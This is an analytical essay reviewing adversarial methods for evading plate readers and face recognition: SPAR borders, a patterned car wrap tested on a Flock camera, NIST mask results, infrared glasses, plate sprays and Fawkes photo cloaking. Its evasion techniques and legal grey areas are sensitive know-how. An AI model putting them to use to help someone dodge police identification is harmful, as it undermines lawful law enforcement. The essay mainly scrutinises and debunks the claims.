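SPAR's success rates look low beside those of earlier attacks, most of which altered image files. Kalidasu and Ganapathy compare their results with six of these attacks. Three of the six, by Gu and colleagues (2020), Kwon and Baek (2021), and Jiamsuchon and colleagues (2023, on Thai plate readers), required changing the picture after the camera had taken it and before the software read it, which a driver can't do. In *Spot Evasion Attacks*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2019) marked the plate with small spots that could pass for dirt, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy list only a digital result for them.

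The main earlier physical test is in *RoLMA* (Zha, Meng and colleagues, 2019), which shone spots of light onto the plate from a device attached to the car. It attacked HyperLPR, a widely used reader, and accounted for other light sources and the camera's position. Its physical impersonation attack succeeded 91.4% of the time. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tried a border around the plate, the idea that SPAR develops, but their physical test was one photograph in ideal conditions.

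| Attack | Digital disruption | Digital impersonation | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.4% impersonation |
| Qian and colleagues | – | 93.3% | None |
| Kwon and Baek | 85.0% | – | None |
| Jiamsuchon and colleagues | 91.0% | 70.0% | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 95.6% | – | One photograph |
| SPAR | 72.5% | 15.9% | 49.2% disruption, 13.8% impersonation |

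The comparison includes no rates for Gu and colleagues. SPAR's disruption figures measure the reduction in correct reads, which is slightly different from the attack success rate that the other figures measure.

In their version of this table, Kalidasu and Ganapathy use SPAR's best-light results, 60.0% and 17.8%, instead of the averages. They say they did this because nobody before them had run physical tests in difficult light. But they also credit Zha and colleagues with identifying changes in lighting as a key challenge, which is in tension with that explanation.

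Zha and colleagues' impersonation rate is still far higher than SPAR's, but the two groups attacked different software. Light on the plate can change the characters directly, which a border can't do. The light device also has a legal problem in Texas, which specifically forbids illuminated attachments that interfere with reading a plate.

### Jordan's sticker and Harari's frame

Two other designs have had far more publicity than SPAR. Benn Jordan, a musician who makes videos about technology, presented a transparent licence-plate sticker in one of them, which TheTVDB's *Breaking The Creepy AI in Police Cameras* (2025) dates to 26 August 2025. Max Harari offers a free program that computes a patterned frame for a particular plate.

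Jordan did test a printed sticker on camera. He built a plate reader for about $250 and filmed a novelty plate with and without the sticker. Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025) reports that the system either misread the characters or missed the plate altogether, depending on the pattern. Jordan tested commercial software as well as free models, so in that respect his test was closer to a deployed system than SPAR's. But he used his own camera at low speeds. He also took apart a Motorola reader made for police cars, but did not test the sticker on it.

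The software read the bare plate correctly, so the plate was a useful control. But Jordan didn't publish a count of successes and failures, and he said that some patterns had not worked. He also didn't film a sticker with random dots for comparison, which matters because any dark specks on a plate may confuse the software, just as mud does.

Press reports made the result sound firmer. Carscoops wrote that the software "often misclassifies" the plate and doesn't record it, but gave no figures. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* called the patterns invisible, although a photograph on Hackaday shows black specks on the test plate. Jordan hoped to make an invisible version later. He also suggested that a suitable pattern might work on a plate holder that leaves the plate uncovered. Harari cites Jordan's work as the inspiration for the frame.

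Harari reports on his project page, *scarecrow*, that the detector's confidence in one test plate fell from 0.84 to 0.00, which he calls "full evasion". He obtained this result in simulation, with white-box access to the detector, and has not reported testing the design on a printed object. SPAR's disruption border left fast-alpr's detector with an average confidence of 0.766 in the digital test. These figures don't show which design is better, because SPAR needs the detector to draw a large box and Harari's frame needs it to draw none.

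Harari writes on his page that he hasn't tested the frame on a real plate reader and that its effect on other detectors, including Flock's, is untested. He asks anyone with access to such a camera to try it. Blaze Media repeated the claim of full evasion and mentioned only near the end that he had not used a Flock camera. It added that his research indicates the frame should work across different hardware and models, which is a much stronger claim than Harari makes on his page.

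Neither man has reported a result from a deployed camera, though the maker of the car wrap in the next section did involve a Flock camera.

### Legal in Texas, perhaps

Kalidasu and Ganapathy call their border street-legal, but they argue this only for Texas. Texas law forbids a "sticker, decal, emblem, or other insignia" that interferes with reading the plate. They cite *United States v. Granado* (2002), in which a federal appeals court held that a plate frame is not an insignia. Later rulings established that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the plate's text, but SPAR doesn't cover any.

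The law also covers a plate with a "coating, covering, or protective substance", and the researchers argue that a border outside the plate is none of these. The wording of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2195*, in force since September 2023, weakens this argument because it also includes "other material" that distorts a plate's "detectability". A prosecutor could say this describes a pattern computed to make a detector miss the plate. The defence could answer that the law concerns material on the plate itself, and that the border is a separate object behind it. The researchers cite no ruling on a border designed to confuse software.

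In Florida the same defence would be harder to make. The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) forbid attaching material "onto or around" a plate if it interferes with detecting or recording any of the plate's features. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) made a knowing violation a misdemeanour, and since October 2025 the state has separately banned devices that obscure plates. News4JAX's *Florida law challenged in federal court after drivers face criminal charges* (2026) reports penalties of up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine. It also reports a lawsuit by a firm whose client got a criminal citation over a frame his car dealer supplied.

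The state's highway safety department told police in a memo, *Obscured License Plates* (Kerner, 2025), that frames are legal if they leave the plate number and registration sticker visible. SPAR would seem to meet that condition. However, the memo also quotes the ban on interfering with the ability to record a plate, which SPAR's border is designed to do.

California fines anyone $1,000 for each item they make or sell in the state to obscure a plate from people or electronic readers, and bars motorists from driving with one, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 5201.1*. The law covers products "intended to obscure" a plate as well as those that do, so a seller could face the fine even if the product didn't work.

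## A patterned car wrap in front of a Flock camera

On 7 August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist from Kansas City, tested a computed car-wrap pattern against a Flock camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. He had wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the pattern with the help of Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars. TechSpot quoted him as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective."

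Swearingen calls his project noRecognition. According to press reports, he had run about 31 million tests and defeated all 11 detection models he had tried. Those tests were computer simulations, mostly or entirely of clothing, so they provide little evidence about the Yaris.

### A project about clothing

Two months before the demonstration, *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026) described Swearingen's project to make patterns for shirts, scarves and hoodies. Swearingen had started it about a year earlier, when he was thinking of going to a protest and worried that cameras would identify the people who came. He wanted the patterns to stop software from detecting wearers or linking them to names, but said they would still appear on video.

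Swearingen's program takes a picture of a person in plain clothes, replaces the plain shirt with a generated pattern, and runs detection software on the result. If the software still finds the person, the program changes the pattern and tries again. He later added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error which changes work. His home computer would have taken about seven years to run the search, but a regional start-up programme, Digital Sandbox KC, provided a machine that could do it in three months.

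Swearingen told Wilmore that with this kind of search he would find a new pattern "that defeats some person detector" every second. Each success involves one pattern and one detector, usually in an image file. In June he was testing against ten models, mostly in simulation, and hoped to try the patterns on real cameras by August.

### Eleven models, one at a time

By August the project had 11 models. TechSpot wrote that Swearingen's system had produced patterns that could defeat all of them, and Cluley (2026) wrote in *An "invisible" car?* that "it beats all of them". Readers could easily conclude from these accounts that a single pattern defeats all 11 models.

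Swearingen claimed less. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he called beating a single model "a solved problem for me" and said he was still looking for one pattern that works across many. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* reports that, by the project's own admission, none of its patterns reliably fools all 11. This matters to a buyer because a shirt carries only one pattern.

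According to the Italian site Assodigitale, the project also cautions that its scores come from digital tests, in which the program simulates both the printing and the filming and has full access to the models' internals. The plate border and the early T-shirts also had their highest success rates in white-box digital tests like these.

Press reports also linked the 11 models to well-known companies. TechSpot wrote that they include software "used in systems associated with" Flock plate readers, Axon body cameras and Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. A week later, Cluley wrote that they include "the software behind" Flock's readers, which is a stronger claim. The amateur-radio site hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), named after the project's research platform, summarises the project's research page and lists these models:

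| Task | Models |
|---|---|
| Detecting people | YOLOv8n, YOLOv5s, SSD-MobileNetV2, ResNet34-SSD, and a version of YOLOv5 taken from a surveillance camera |
| Detecting faces | InsightFace, FaceNet-MTCNN, MTCNN, RetinaFace |
| Recognising faces | ArcFace, FaceNet |

None of the entries has Flock, Axon or Clearview in its name, and none is for detecting vehicles or reading plates. The standard versions of YOLO can also detect cars, so a pattern that confuses them on a shirt might have some effect on a Toyota. Swearingen may also have run separate simulations for the wrap, but these accounts give no results from them.

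### 148 misses in 240 trials

The most interesting of the 11 is the YOLOv5 detector, which, according to hamradio.my, comes from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras in use. The project could therefore attack a real product's own model instead of a stand-in, although neither hamradio.my nor Assodigitale names the manufacturer.

In simulation, the camera's detector missed people in patterned clothing in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%), the project's best result on that model. The project reports 90% on the ordinary, openly published YOLOv5. The camera's detector was therefore considerably harder to fool, even though the program could inspect both models.

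The testing method has some strengths. The project scores each pattern on people whose pictures it didn't use to compute the pattern, and it reports results for the worst camera angle. It also tests a solid black garment of the same size and subtracts that garment's rate from the pattern's. In hamradio.my's example, if black clothing causes 10% of misses and the pattern 65%, the project attributes 55 percentage points to the pattern. Many of the academic papers in earlier sections lack this control.

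However, the 148 misses out of 240 presumably include those that black clothing would also have caused. hamradio.my doesn't give the rate for black clothing on this detector. If that rate was close to the 12.8% that Wang and colleagues found for random camouflage on YOLOv5, the pattern would still account for most of the misses.

Swearingen also chose his best patterns from an enormous number of candidates, which tends to inflate the best score (see the later section on testing).

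### The Yaris in August and September

The first reports of the car test described a clear success. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was* reported in August that the camera recorded the car but apparently failed to classify it as one. The article added that this was "still a single test" and that Donut Media had yet to release its video. Cluley mentioned that the wheels had been a challenge. He added that the pattern covered the car's body but left the number plate visible, because hiding a plate is illegal.

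Donut Media's video followed in September. Carscoops described what happened as the team covered more of the car:

| State of the Yaris | Response of the camera |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected the car with over 90% confidence |
| Pattern on the body | Still detected the car, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
| Pattern on the body and windows | Did not trigger |

The August reports don't mention covered windows or a failed attempt. TechSpot had written that Donut Media would publish video of the Def Con test, so the video probably shows the same demonstration. If so, the claim "we proved it was effective" omitted that the wrap had failed until the team covered the windows. If the video shows a different occasion, the body wrap still failed on a Flock camera at least once. Either way, the camera will probably detect a car if only its bodywork is wrapped.

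Covering the windows also makes it harder to say why the camera failed. A car without visible windows looks less like a car whatever the colour of the vinyl, and a detector trained on ordinary traffic was probably trained on very few such cars. The team could have tested this by covering the body and windows in plain black, the control the project uses for clothing. Carscoops mentions no such test, which is a serious gap because a plain grey rectangle had a large effect in the clothing experiments.

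Carscoops says the body wrap failed because Flock cameras also look at details such as the wheels and the heat signature, but it doesn't say how anyone established this. The wheels fit with what Swearingen said in August. Heat is a less convincing explanation, since vinyl on the windows would do little to hide a warm engine or exhaust, yet the camera stopped triggering. If the camera does sense heat, heat alone was evidently not enough to trigger it.

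The successful version would also be hard to use on a road. Carscoops called it a "wildly impractical proof of concept" because the film blocked the driver's view through the windows. According to Centrum.cz, Czech law doesn't forbid a patterned wrap on the bodywork, but front side windows with film on them must let through at least 70% of the light.

### Which camera it was

None of these accounts identifies the camera's owner, model or software version. They also don't report how many times the Yaris passed the camera, how fast, or at what distance. Cluley calls the camera "live", which could mean that it was a working part of Flock's network or only that it was switched on.

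The difference matters because Flock cameras, according to Engadget, send their footage wirelessly to a database, where AI software catalogues it for searches. A car that the camera's own software misses might still turn up in the database if the camera uploads the footage and the database's software detects the car. Testing a disconnected camera would not show whether this happens.

According to Carscoops, the figure of over 90% came from the camera's internal coding, so someone must have been able to read the camera's scores. A motorist driving past a police camera can't do that. The testers, or somebody helping them, may have controlled the camera.

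The description "a Flock camera" isn't enough to identify a deployed system, because Flock cameras can end up in private hands. Distractify's *Water Boarding A Camera In 2026* (2026) describes a TikTok user who showed thousands of licence plates per second to a Flock camera he said he owned. Commenters doubted that the camera was connected to anything, and nothing links it to the Yaris.

### What counted as a miss

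The reports also disagree about what the camera failed to do.

| Account | Reported result with the pattern |
|---|---|
| Carscoops, August | Recorded the car but didn't classify it as a car |
| Cluley | Recorded the car, but the software logged nothing |
| Assodigitale | Produced no alert, but kept the video |
| Centrum.cz | Did not detect a vehicle |
| Carscoops, September | Did not trigger |

If the only result was that no alert appeared, it means very little unless the Yaris was on a list of wanted vehicles, which isn't stated in any of the accounts. An empty log would be much stronger evidence, because police who searched the records later would not find the car.

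The September explanation is also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Swearingen said the camera doesn't take and save a photo when its confidence is too low, whereas Assodigitale reported that the system kept the video of the car. Both could be true if the camera stores video separately from stills, but then somebody could still find the car in the video despite the wrap.

A log from the camera would settle most of this if it showed entries for the bare car and none for the wrapped one at known times. Assodigitale notes that nobody had published the camera's alert logs. Centrum.cz adds that there was no complete recording or independent audit before Donut Media released its video.

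The Yaris's number plate was uncovered, so software that searches the whole picture for plates could have read it even if it didn't recognise the Yaris as a car. If the camera really logged nothing, it probably looks for a vehicle first and reads a plate only after finding one. A camera that looks for the plate first might record it as usual, so the result may not apply to other manufacturers' cameras.

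### 75% and 0.25

Swearingen's explanation for the miss depends on a confidence threshold. According to Carscoops, he says that a Flock camera won't take and save a photo unless it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. Assodigitale reports a much lower threshold, 25%, for the project's digital tests.

The lower threshold makes evasion harder. On the project's website, the software detects a person in an ordinary T-shirt with a confidence of 0.89, so a printed garment has to lower the score by more than 0.64 to get below 0.25. The bare Yaris scored over 0.90, so a wrap would need to lower its score by only a little more than 0.15 to get below 0.75. In this respect, the test was stricter for the simulated clothing than for the real car, although scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

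If the fully wrapped car scored 0.60, a camera with a threshold of 0.75 would ignore it, while one with a threshold of 0.50 would save a picture. Flock could then detect the car by lowering the threshold, without training its software on the pattern. The cameras would also save more pictures of things that aren't cars, but an unnecessary photo of a bin does less harm than sending police after the wrong driver. Carscoops doesn't give the score of the fully wrapped Yaris, so readers can't tell how far Flock would have to lower the threshold to detect it.

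The project chose the 0.25 setting for its own simulations, so only the 75% is a claim about Flock's product. Flock doesn't appear to have confirmed that figure or replied publicly to the demonstration. Swearingen may have read it from the camera's software or inferred it from when the camera triggered, but Carscoops doesn't say which. Flock's setting could also differ between camera models and software versions.

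### One car and one camera

If the video is accurate, a real Flock camera can fail to trigger on a car that it detected with high confidence before the team covered it. A simulation could not have established this. The video doesn't give a success rate, because Carscoops doesn't report how many passes the car made. It also doesn't show what would happen with a larger car, from another angle, or at night under infrared lamps.

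Any success rate for the wrap would also need to be compared with the camera's ordinary failure rate. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions a report by the town of Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Misreading a plate is different from missing a whole car, and Roseville's cameras may have been unusually bad, but one missed detection could still be an ordinary failure. In the video, the camera detected the same car both bare and with its body wrapped, which makes an ordinary failure less likely. Several passes in each state with the same results would make it even less likely.

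A wrap that works on most cameras may also be worse than no wrap. If one camera detects the Yaris, police would have a picture of a car that, as Carscoops puts it, would stand out among a million others. They could look for it by eye in footage from the cameras that missed it.

Still, Swearingen has done more testing than most people who make such claims. Schneier wrote of adversarial clothing that "without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology", and a trial on Flock's own hardware is at least the right kind of test. The designers of the plate frames never ran one. The project also reports the limits of its simulations, and Donut Media kept the failed attempt in its video rather than showing only the last run.

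The credit doesn't extend to the products noRecognition is selling. Its crowdfunding campaign offers clothing, and Centrum.cz describes the car as a demonstration, not something a customer can order. In June, Swearingen wanted to wear one of his patterns in front of a camera "and watch it disappear", but none of the accounts cited here reports a count from such a test. The published rates for clothing come from simulation, and the physical test used a car with its windows covered. Fast Company Middle East also reports that each garment will carry its own pattern, so even a good physical test of one hoodie would not show whether another works.

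The evidence is even less direct for face recognition. That same August, Swearingen gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference called "Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?" According to the notes for a Shared Security Podcast interview with him, which has the same title, detecting a person and recognising a face are different problems. hamradio.my rates the patterns' effect on the face recognition models ArcFace and FaceNet as "High" but gives no success rate for either, and its two figures, 61.7% and 90%, are for software that detects people.

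## Face masks, infrared-blocking glasses and plate sprays

A surgical mask hides the nose and mouth from any camera, and lens coatings and plate sprays are supposed to change the light that reaches the sensor. Unlike patterned clothes and car wraps, these products need no computed pattern, so they are easier to test. Comparing pictures taken with and without the product is often enough.

The Covid pandemic led to by far the largest comparison of this kind. In 2020 people all over the world began covering half their faces with masks, and companies that sell face recognition had a strong motive to make their software work despite the masks. NIST, the American standards institute, tested the software before and after the companies had time to adapt it.

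### Five million digital masks

For the first round, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms that developers submitted between April 2019 and March 2020. They used about a million portraits from applications for immigration benefits and 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States. A program drew a plain mask on each webcam picture, and the algorithms compared it with an unmasked portrait, much as an airport gate compares a masked traveller with a passport photo.

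The main measure was the false non-match rate, or miss rate:

$$\text{FNMR}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(u_i - T)$$

Here *u_i* is the similarity score for the *i*-th pair of photographs of the same person, *T* is the threshold, and *H* is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The result is the share of same-person pairs that the software fails to match. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that, without masks, it wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

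The most accurate algorithms missed about 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of faces in the largest mask, which covered roughly 70% of the face. Other algorithms that missed less than 1% of bare faces missed 20% to 50% of masked ones.

The table gives NIST's results for three of the algorithms with a wide, light-blue mask.

| Developer | No mask | Mask below the nose | Mask over the nose | Mask up to near the eyes |
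|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGlint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Neurotechnology | 1.0% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 44.6% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% |

The three products differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point on bare faces, but by more than 60 points on people wearing an ordinary mask correctly. Someone who wore a mask to avoid recognition in early 2020 would have been well protected against one of these products and hardly at all against another, and could not have predicted which from their accuracy on bare faces.

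Wide masks caused about twice as many misses as rounder ones. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, and NIST couldn't explain why. Some algorithms failed before comparing faces because they either couldn't find a face or rejected it without making a template. For a few, this happened with nearly every masked picture.

NIST's results suggest that the fabric alone may well account for much of the success of the patterned mask from the earlier section, which cut re-identification on CCTV to about 3%. In NIST's tests, a plain blue mask made one commercial algorithm miss nearly two thirds of faces. NIST used different software and much better pictures, however, so its rates can't be compared directly with the CCTV figure.

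### What the updates restored

Some developers reacted within months. In their October talk, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) showed that one company's miss rate on masked faces had fallen from 43% before March to 5% by July. They estimated that masks had set face recognition back by two to three years.

NIST's second report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, November 2020), added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. NIST didn't know which ones developers had adapted for masks. A few developers had cut their miss rates to about a tenth, but the median miss rate for masked faces had fallen by only about a quarter, and some algorithms that did well on unmasked faces still missed 10% to 40% of masked ones. The best miss rates hardly changed, at 2.4% to 5%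 with a mask and 0.3% to 0.5% without, so the early updates mostly helped companies that had started far behind.

Ngan and colleagues outline how software can handle masks. It first checks whether the face is masked. If so, it makes a template from the area around the eyes and compares that with a template of the same area in the stored photograph. If both faces are bare, it compares the whole face as usual. Because the software only has to ignore the covered area, not reconstruct it, one update can make all plain masks less effective at once.

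The newest figures come from Neurotechnology, a company that took part in NIST's tests. Its *FRTE Face Masks Effects* summarises NIST's results as of 20 December 2023, when developers had submitted 263 algorithms. The best one missed 0.60% of masked faces and 0.13% of unmasked ones. Neurotechnology came third on masked faces, missing 0.75%. In the first round, its algorithm had missed 34.5% of faces with an ordinary mask.

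| Date of results | Best, no mask | Best, masked |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 0.3% | About 5% (largest mask) |
| November 2020 | 0.3–0.5% | 2.4–5% |
| December 2023 | 0.13% | 0.60% |

The 2023 figures aren't perfectly comparable with the earlier ones, because Neurotechnology gives the rate of false matches as one in a million, ten times stricter than in 2020. A stricter threshold normally causes more misses, so if that rate is correct, the software has improved even more than the table suggests. The company has an interest in looking good, but it also reports that two competitors did better.

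The best algorithm of 2023 missed masked faces between four and five times as often as bare ones, but it recognised more than 99% of masked faces. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* web page, last updated in March 2025, still lists the November 2020 report as its publication on masks, so anyone who relies only on NIST's written reports will overestimate how much a mask protects them now.

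### From a passport check to a street

NIST's masked travellers were looking at a camera that an attendant had pointed at them, and the software compared each of them with one stored photograph. Against the 16,000 names on the Walthamstow watchlist, a false match rate of one in 100,000 would give

$$16{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.16$$

false matches for each passer-by, or roughly one for every six people. No police force could work with that many, so its threshold has to be stricter than NIST's was in 2020, and a masked face would fall below it more often. Poor angles and low picture quality also make recognition harder. In June 2026 Patrick Grother, one of the three NIST researchers, included both among the cases where face recognition still fails, according to a summary by Liguori (2026), in *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*. A mask on the street probably prevents more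 matches than 0.60% would suggest.

It's hard to say how many more. Video gives the software extra chances, but Ngan and colleagues warn that trying again may not help if an algorithm consistently fails on masks. That would benefit someone trying to avoid recognition, because an algorithm that fails on one frame would tend to fail on the next.

NIST's masks were also drawings, all in plain colours and fitted to each face, whereas real masks slip and can upset a camera's exposure. NIST didn't add glasses or goggles. Dark glasses worn with a mask would hide much of the area around the eyes that updated software relies on, so NIST's results are of little use for predicting how well the software would handle that combination.

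Masks can also cause false matches. When both photographs showed a masked face, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches as usual, because masks make strangers look more alike. In the more common case of a masked face and an unmasked stored photograph, false matches became slightly rarer.

### Glasses that reflect infrared light

In July 2025 the online glasses seller Zenni Optical introduced ID Guard, a lens coating that reflects near-infrared light and gives the lenses a faint pink sheen. Help Net Security's *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking* (2025) repeated the company's description of it as "a shield for your face". Zenni Optical's *Can These Lenses Really Disrupt Facial Recognition?* describes the coating more cautiously, as reflecting "portions of near-infrared light".

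The coating apparently began as a way to make glasses more comfortable outdoors, not as a privacy product. Doud (2025) reports this on the technology site Techlicious, citing Zenni's director of digital innovation.

*Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* describes a physical test of the glasses by 404 Media. Face ID would not unlock an iPhone while the user wore them, and the wearer's eyes appeared black in photographs from infrared cameras. The site concluded that the glasses "technically" work, but that somebody who took an ordinary photograph of the wearer in daylight would still have "a good chance" of finding a match in a face database.

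That last remark is a sensible judgement, not a measured result. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases*, a 2026 newsletter article, later repeated it more firmly, telling readers that in such a photograph they are "still perfectly identifiable". Even without a special test, it is clear that the coating would make little difference, because an ordinary daylight photograph records visible light, and the coating lets most of that light through so that the wearer can see.

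With infrared light, the camera's own lamp usually illuminates the face. The light has to pass through the lens to reach the eye and then pass through it again on the way back. If the lens lets through a fraction *t* of the light each time, the eye's brightness in the picture, compared with no glasses, is

$$B = t^2$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the lens transmits 20% of infrared light and 95% of visible light. Because light crosses the lens twice, the eye keeps 4% of its brightness in the infrared picture and about 90% in an ordinary one. The glasses can therefore look almost clear to a person and black to an infrared camera. The rest of the infrared lamp's light reflects off the lens like a mirror and mostly misses the camera.

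| Camera | Light it records | Effect of the coating |
|---|---|---|
| Phone camera or street camera in daylight | Visible | Very little |
| Face ID | Infrared from the phone | Hides the eyes, and the phone stays locked |
| Security camera at night with infrared lamps | Infrared from the lamps | Should darken the eyes but leaves the rest of the face visible |

The Face ID result is real, but it is weak evidence about the last row. Notebookcheck's *Zenni Optical unveils ID Guard* reports that the coating targets infrared light in a range similar to Face ID's, but a security camera's lamps may use different wavelengths. Face ID also normally checks that the user's eyes are open and looking at the phone. It is designed to keep the phone locked when a match is uncertain, and the owner can type a passcode instead. A police search doesn't need to reject uncertain matches, and may list the stored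 faces that look most similar.

At night, the glasses would leave the nose, mouth and jaw in view, which are the parts a medical mask mostly covers. They might still prevent some matches. In the walk-through trials described earlier, safety goggles cut the odds of a correct identification to about a quarter, though goggles also cover the bridge of the nose and much of the skin around the eyes. To measure the coating's effect, a tester would film the same people at night in coated and uncoated lenses and count the matches, because a photograph of blacked-out eyes doesn't show how often recognition fails.

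Many of the systems that worry privacy campaigners, including the British police cameras described earlier, use ordinary pictures rather than infrared light. Doud writes that most face recognition uses infrared, which may be true of phones and some door locks.

### Infrared lights in a hood

The hood of Urban Privacy's Urban Ghost coat has infrared lights meant to make the area around the face so bright that night-vision cameras can't record the wearer's features.

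This also depends on which wavelengths the camera detects. Many security cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light by day, because it would spoil the colours, and move the filter aside at night. The same coat could therefore overwhelm a camera at night but have no visible effect by day. How well it works at night would depend on the distance, how bright the hood is compared with the camera's own lamps, and how quickly the camera adjusts its exposure.

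An infrared hood also attracts attention. It looks like an ordinary coat to passers-by, but a guard watching the night camera sees a glowing patch moving through the picture. Even if the system fails to match the face, a person detector or the guard may still follow the wearer from one camera to the next.

### Sprays and covers for number plates

Sellers of number-plate sprays usually promise that a clear, glossy coating will reflect a camera's flash and leave the plate too bright to read. But a glossy surface, such as a shop window, reflects a flash back at the camera only when the camera is squarely in front of it.

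A glossy surface reflects light away at the same angle at which it arrived. Take a camera 4 metres above the road and a plate half a metre above it, 15 metres away. The flash comes down at an angle of

$$\arctan\frac{4 - 0.5}{15} \approx 13^\circ$$

and leaves the glossy surface still heading downwards at 13 degrees. It hits the road about two metres from the car and never returns to the lens. The plate itself is retroreflective, so a roadside camera already has to cope with a bright reflection, and a thin layer of gloss adds very little to it.

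Even a spray that did spoil a flash photograph might fail against a plate reader with infrared lamps. Many such readers filter out most visible light and use a short exposure suited to the plate's strong reflection, so the plate stands out against a dark car. To defeat these readers, the spray would have to change how the plate reflects infrared light, which nobody can judge by eye or with an ordinary phone camera. Zenni's lenses, for example, look nearly clear to the eye but appear black in infrared.

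Conversely, a sprayed plate being readable in an ordinary photograph doesn't prove that an infrared reader could read it. A test has to use the type of camera named in the claim.

Some plastic covers are tinted, and others are supposed to hide the characters from a high camera while leaving them readable from the car behind. For the camera in the example above, the viewing angle is about 7 degrees when the car is 30 metres away and about 24 degrees at 8 metres. A cover that works only at steep angles would therefore leave the plate readable in the earlier pictures, if the camera takes several and can resolve the characters at that distance. It would be even less effective against a reader mounted on a patrol car, which views the plate from almost directly behind.

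*Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* says that paint over a plate will defeat plate recognition and is illegal. It cites no test, but the claim hardly needs one, because if the paint completely covers the characters, the camera receives no light from them and the software has nothing to read. A police officer can't read the plate either, and will notice at once. Sprays and covers appeal to buyers because they are supposed to block the camera while leaving the plate readable to an officer, although laws like those in Texas and Florida can apply to them too.

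A fair test of a spray would be cheap. It would need one working plate reader and one car, driven past many times with a clean plate and many times with a sprayed one, by day and by night. The tester would then publish how often the reader got the number right in each case. The clean passes are essential because, with cameras as unreliable as Roseville reported its own to be, an ineffective spray could seem to work.

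## Claimed defences that failed later tests

Fawkes is a free program that makes small changes to photographs before their owner posts them online. If a face-recognition company collects the altered photographs, its software is supposed to fail to recognise the owner on camera. In a test published by its developers, Fawkes worked every time against three commercial services. Within about a year of its release, other researchers had shown how a company could undo the protection. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026).

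Companies that sell face recognition may also claim that a photograph or a mask can't fool their product, when they know only that the software withstood the tricks they tried.

### Changing the photograph instead of the face

The accessories described so far change what the camera records. Fawkes instead changes the stored photographs that the software compares with the camera's image. If a company's only pictures of a woman are altered ones from social media, her face should no longer match them, even if she wears no accessory.

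Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, call the alteration a cloak. Their program picks another person whose face is very unlike the user's. It then alters each of her photographs so that its embedding moves towards that person's:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\, \Phi(x \oplus \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \rho$$

Here *x* is her photograph, *x_T* is a photograph of the other person, *δ* is the cloak, and *Φ* is a model that turns a picture into an embedding. The limit *ρ* keeps the change too small for people to notice easily.

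The user doesn't have the company's model, so the cloak has to work on a model it wasn't computed on. To make this more likely, the team also computed "robust" cloaks on a model they had trained to ignore small alterations, because a change that misleads such a model is more likely to mislead others.

For the commercial test, the researchers used pictures of one team member. They uploaded 50 cloaked photographs to each service and then asked it to identify 32 new, unaltered ones. The table shows the share each service failed to identify.

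| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) repeated the test a year later with 100 people instead of one. They used photographs of 530 celebrities, and for Amazon they added about a million photographs of strangers. They ran Fawkes from its developers' code at the strongest setting and compared it with LowKey, their own cloaking tool. This table gives the share of new photographs that the services identified correctly, so lower numbers mean better protection.

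| Stored photographs | Amazon, first match | Amazon, top 50 matches | Azure, first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes gave 100% protection in its original test, but in a later test by Cherepanova and colleagues it lowered Amazon's rate of correct first matches by only 16 percentage points. It made almost no difference to how often the right person appeared in a list of 50 candidates, which is closer to what a detective sees. Cherepanova and colleagues had a rival tool, and so an interest in showing that Fawkes was weak, but their test was also much harder. By their account, the original test searched a gallery of only 50 images.

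LowKey alters a photograph so that its embedding moves away from the original's in four models at once. Its program also includes face detection and cropping, because the alterations must still work after a real system performs those steps. In tests against two commercial products, LowKey looked nearly perfect.

### The photograph stays the same while the software changes

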